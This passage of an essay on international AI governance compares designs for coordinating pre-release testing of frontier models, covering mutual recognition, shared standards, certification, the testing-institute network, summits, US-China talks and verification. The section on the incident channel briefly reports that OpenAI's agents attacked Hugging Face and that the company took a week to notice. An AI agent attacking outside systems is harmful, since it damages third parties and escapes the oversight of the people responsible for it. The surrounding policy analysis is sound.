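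A government that relies on a foreign test needs to know how thorough it was. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests weighting testers' hours by their access to the model. An hour with the model's full weights counts as one hour, an hour with permission to fine-tune as 0.7, and an hour with only an ordinary connection as 0.2. A team that spent 1,000 hours on an ordinary connection would get credit for 200, and less if it wasn't independent of the developer. Mehta describes these values as placeholders and designed the system for models that companies use internally, but governments would need something similar to compare tests before release.

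Another design is a shared minimum standard that national bodies apply. Mehta takes this idea from banking, which has no global regulator. The Basel Committee sets standards, and supervisors such as the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank apply them. For AI, the EU's AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI would each apply the same standard at home. If the standard required stronger safeguards before a model with this test result could go on sale, the American officials in the example would be breaking it. Other members could complain but couldn't overrule those officials.

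*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes trade penalties for countries that ignore a minimum standard for AI regulation. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models, after checking that their regulators met the standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. The proposal borrows from the bodies that audit countries on aviation safety, shipping and money laundering. For example, if the United States ignored the standard, it could lose its certificate, and its partners would then have to stop buying American products that depend on AI.

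That is a very large penalty for one bad release, and it is hard to imagine Britain or Japan imposing it on the United States. The threat would be more credible against a small country that hoped to attract developers by having no rules. It would be weak against open weights, because people can download a model without importing anything that customs could stop.

The most ambitious design is an international body that sets the standard, tests models itself and can refuse a release, so it could block the American model in the example. If it could only set the standard and test models, it would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can both veto action there.

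| Design | Who tests | Who can refuse a release | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The developer's home government, usually | Each government, for its own market | Their developers face separate tests in each country |
| Shared minimum standard | National bodies, to a common standard | Each government, for its own market | Nothing automatic, though members may trust their models less |
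| Certified jurisdictions | National bodies, which an international organisation audits | National regulators | They lose export markets and perhaps access to chips |
| International body | The body's own staff, or testers it approves | The body, if members give it that power | Depends on whether members also agree on sanctions |

### The safety institutes

The closest thing to a shared testing system is a network that began at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement on the science of AI safety. Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here’s what should happen next* (2024) noted at the time that experts didn't agree on what separated a "frontier" model from an "advanced" one, or on what counted as red-teaming. The network, which does not include China, started work in November 2024. Its members, according to the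 Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. Later exercises compared how well safeguards work in different languages and examined how to test agents. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, largely by finding out why two laboratories get different results from what should be the same test. Mutual recognition would be impossible without that work, but no release depended on the exercises.

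In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the work fairly well, since members compare ways of measuring models. They have not promised to act on each other's results.

Britain and Canada went slightly further in the autumn of 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) reproduces their agreement to develop compatible security standards "to enable recognition" and to explore coordinated evaluations. They also plan to exchange sensitive reports through intelligence channels they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If they eventually recognise each other's tests, it will be the first such arrangement in this field. Britain has excellent testers, but neither country has a leading frontier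 developer.

### Summits and signatures

More countries took part in the summits after Seoul, but they were asked to commit to less. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including France, China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The United Kingdom refused partly because the statement was too weak. Its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

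In Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration made up mostly of voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still sign because the declaration did not constrain it.

The summits have been better at producing a common account of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the two-country example, a report like this can bring the governments' estimates of the damage closer together. The UN has set up a scientific panel for a similar purpose, although the United States voted against appointing its members. WAM's *Guterres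 welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel published a brief on the risk of losing human control in September 2026.

The same day, 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. More than 20 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. They wanted companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

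Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders set no thresholds and created no agency or testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France were not listed as signatories at the time. The Call therefore had broad support among countries that buy frontier models, but almost none from the United States and China, which make most of them. The Commission's signature probably mattered most for developers, because the Commission can already fine them.

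On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together by video. The declaration, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting their models down. Evaluators' non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

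A directory like that could help a small country that has no testers of its own. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to raise the subject in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

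### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any of the declarations, because the leading developers are almost all American or Chinese. The two governments' current talks started small, with a discussion of AI risks in Geneva in 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

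After President Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own.

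Before the next round of talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come to discussing release rules. Exchanging methods doesn't oblige either side to run a test or to hold back a model that fails one. It could still be useful, because American officials could learn how Chinese regulators run their filing system and Chinese developers might start testing for cyberattacks.

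Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards stressed their agreement that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions that week. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Xi asked for more coordination to prevent security risks, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

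Even the incident channel needs institutions that neither country fully has. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to share. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so prompt warnings would require much better monitoring inside the companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now.

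### Calls to slow down together

Some of the people who build the models want much more. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a letter calling for international cooperation to develop tools for verifying that a slowdown was happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

Company heads joined the debate after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly on 8 September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Four days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists Elon Musk among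 those who wanted to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These calls fit the incentive argument. Amodei and Altman could stop on their own if they thought that would be enough. They asked instead for a rule that also binds their competitors, and a single company can carry out only one part of Amodei's plan, the evaluators, by itself. The calls also suit companies that are already ahead, which is a reason to examine the details of any plan those companies write. Companies that agree to delay their products may break competition law, so they would probably need a government to set the pace or at least permit the agreement.

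### Who could carry out common rules

A treaty on release would achieve little if the governments that signed it couldn't apply it. The best comparison of governments' capacity to apply such rules is the World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which rated 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy a model. Arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses were equally rare. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response and in sharing information about risks across borders.

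The report is a limited guide to which governments could join. It draws only on public information up to the end of August, so it couldn't count a classified testing programme, and a power that a government has written down but never used can look stronger than it is. The report also states that its results are not a ranking.

Still, a common rule doesn't need 24 capable governments at the start. Britain and the United States have the testers, while the EU and China have more of the legal powers. An early agreement could use existing testers and let each government act under its own powers. Countries with no testers could rely on the shared results.

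### Could anyone check?

The usual objection to coordination is that governments couldn't verify one another's compliance. They can easily see that a model has gone on sale, but it is much harder to tell whether its developer tested it honestly beforehand. Foreign testers who had to wait for the release would be too late to delay it.

One technical proposal, from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is for AI chips to occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training. Inspectors could compare the copies with the developer's records and rerun short stretches of the training to check that they match. This would help reveal a large training run that a country had kept secret. But it would need special features in the chips and access to data centres, and no two rival governments have accepted anything like it. Ansari found that controls on models that are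 already running aren't adequate against a capable state with its own computers, so they wouldn't help much here.

Under a narrower agreement, governments could let foreign or neutral observers watch the tests of any model about to go on sale, without opening every data centre to inspection. This would miss models that a state keeps for its army or intelligence services, but a release rule wouldn't cover those. In the two-country example, a modest chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. In practice, the chance would have to be higher if being first were worth more, or if a country could hide its cheating until it had already won the market.

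Observers also create a security risk. A Chinese expert watching an American cyber test might learn a new method of attack, and so might an American watching a Chinese test. The two governments could reduce this risk by using testers from a country they both trust, or by agreeing to share only whether the model passed. Revealing as little as possible about the model's capabilities would also keep inspections from intensifying the race. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing a rival's capability can make disaster more likely.

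### Low standards, uniform mistakes and permanent leaders

An agreement that every country can sign may be only as strict as the least willing country accepts. The Delhi summit text, for example, attracted more signatures than the Paris one partly because it committed nobody to much. The best answer is a minimum that members may exceed, as in banking, where Switzerland has long required more of its largest banks than the Basel standards do. Companies would lobby to turn the minimum into a maximum, as they have tried to do with American state laws. A small agreement among the countries that produce frontier systems could also start with stricter rules than a declaration with 80 signatures, but it would need China and the United States to agree, which is harder than getting 80 governments to sign a declaration that requires little of them.

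Another objection is that governments learn by trying different approaches. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, made a similar point after the Paris meeting. She supported more technical cooperation but said that states could supervise models in different ways. She has a good case at this stage. Nobody knew in 2023 that a classified cyber test, a European reporting calendar and a Chinese filing system would fail in such different ways. A single world standard might have copied one of them everywhere, and every country would then have missed any danger that its tests missed.

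Countries can learn from one another's rules only if they measure the results in the same way. If they used a common set of tests but each decided how to act on the results, most of the variety in their rules would remain. Mehta also proposes reviewing the shared reporting form at least once a year, with a quicker route when a new kind of risk appears. When a country's experiment with a lax release rule goes badly, other countries suffer too, especially if the developer has published the model's weights.

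Countries without frontier developers have the strongest reason to distrust a joint system. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognised five states that already had the bomb and committed its other members never to acquire one, which many of them still resent. An AI organisation that kept chips from uncertified countries could create a similar divide, particularly if the United States and its allies wrote the certification standard. China would also distrust any rule that preserved countries' relative positions in AI while American companies were ahead.

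How a rule affects followers depends on what it limits. A cap on training would hold them where they are. A duty to test before release delays the leader's model as much as a follower's, and the follower can keep training in the meantime. The leaders who signed the September call also wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluators. A fair agreement would go further and give poorer countries' cybersecurity agencies early access to the strongest models for defence, at an affordable price. American companies might readily agree, but under current export law the access would continue only if the US government allowed it.
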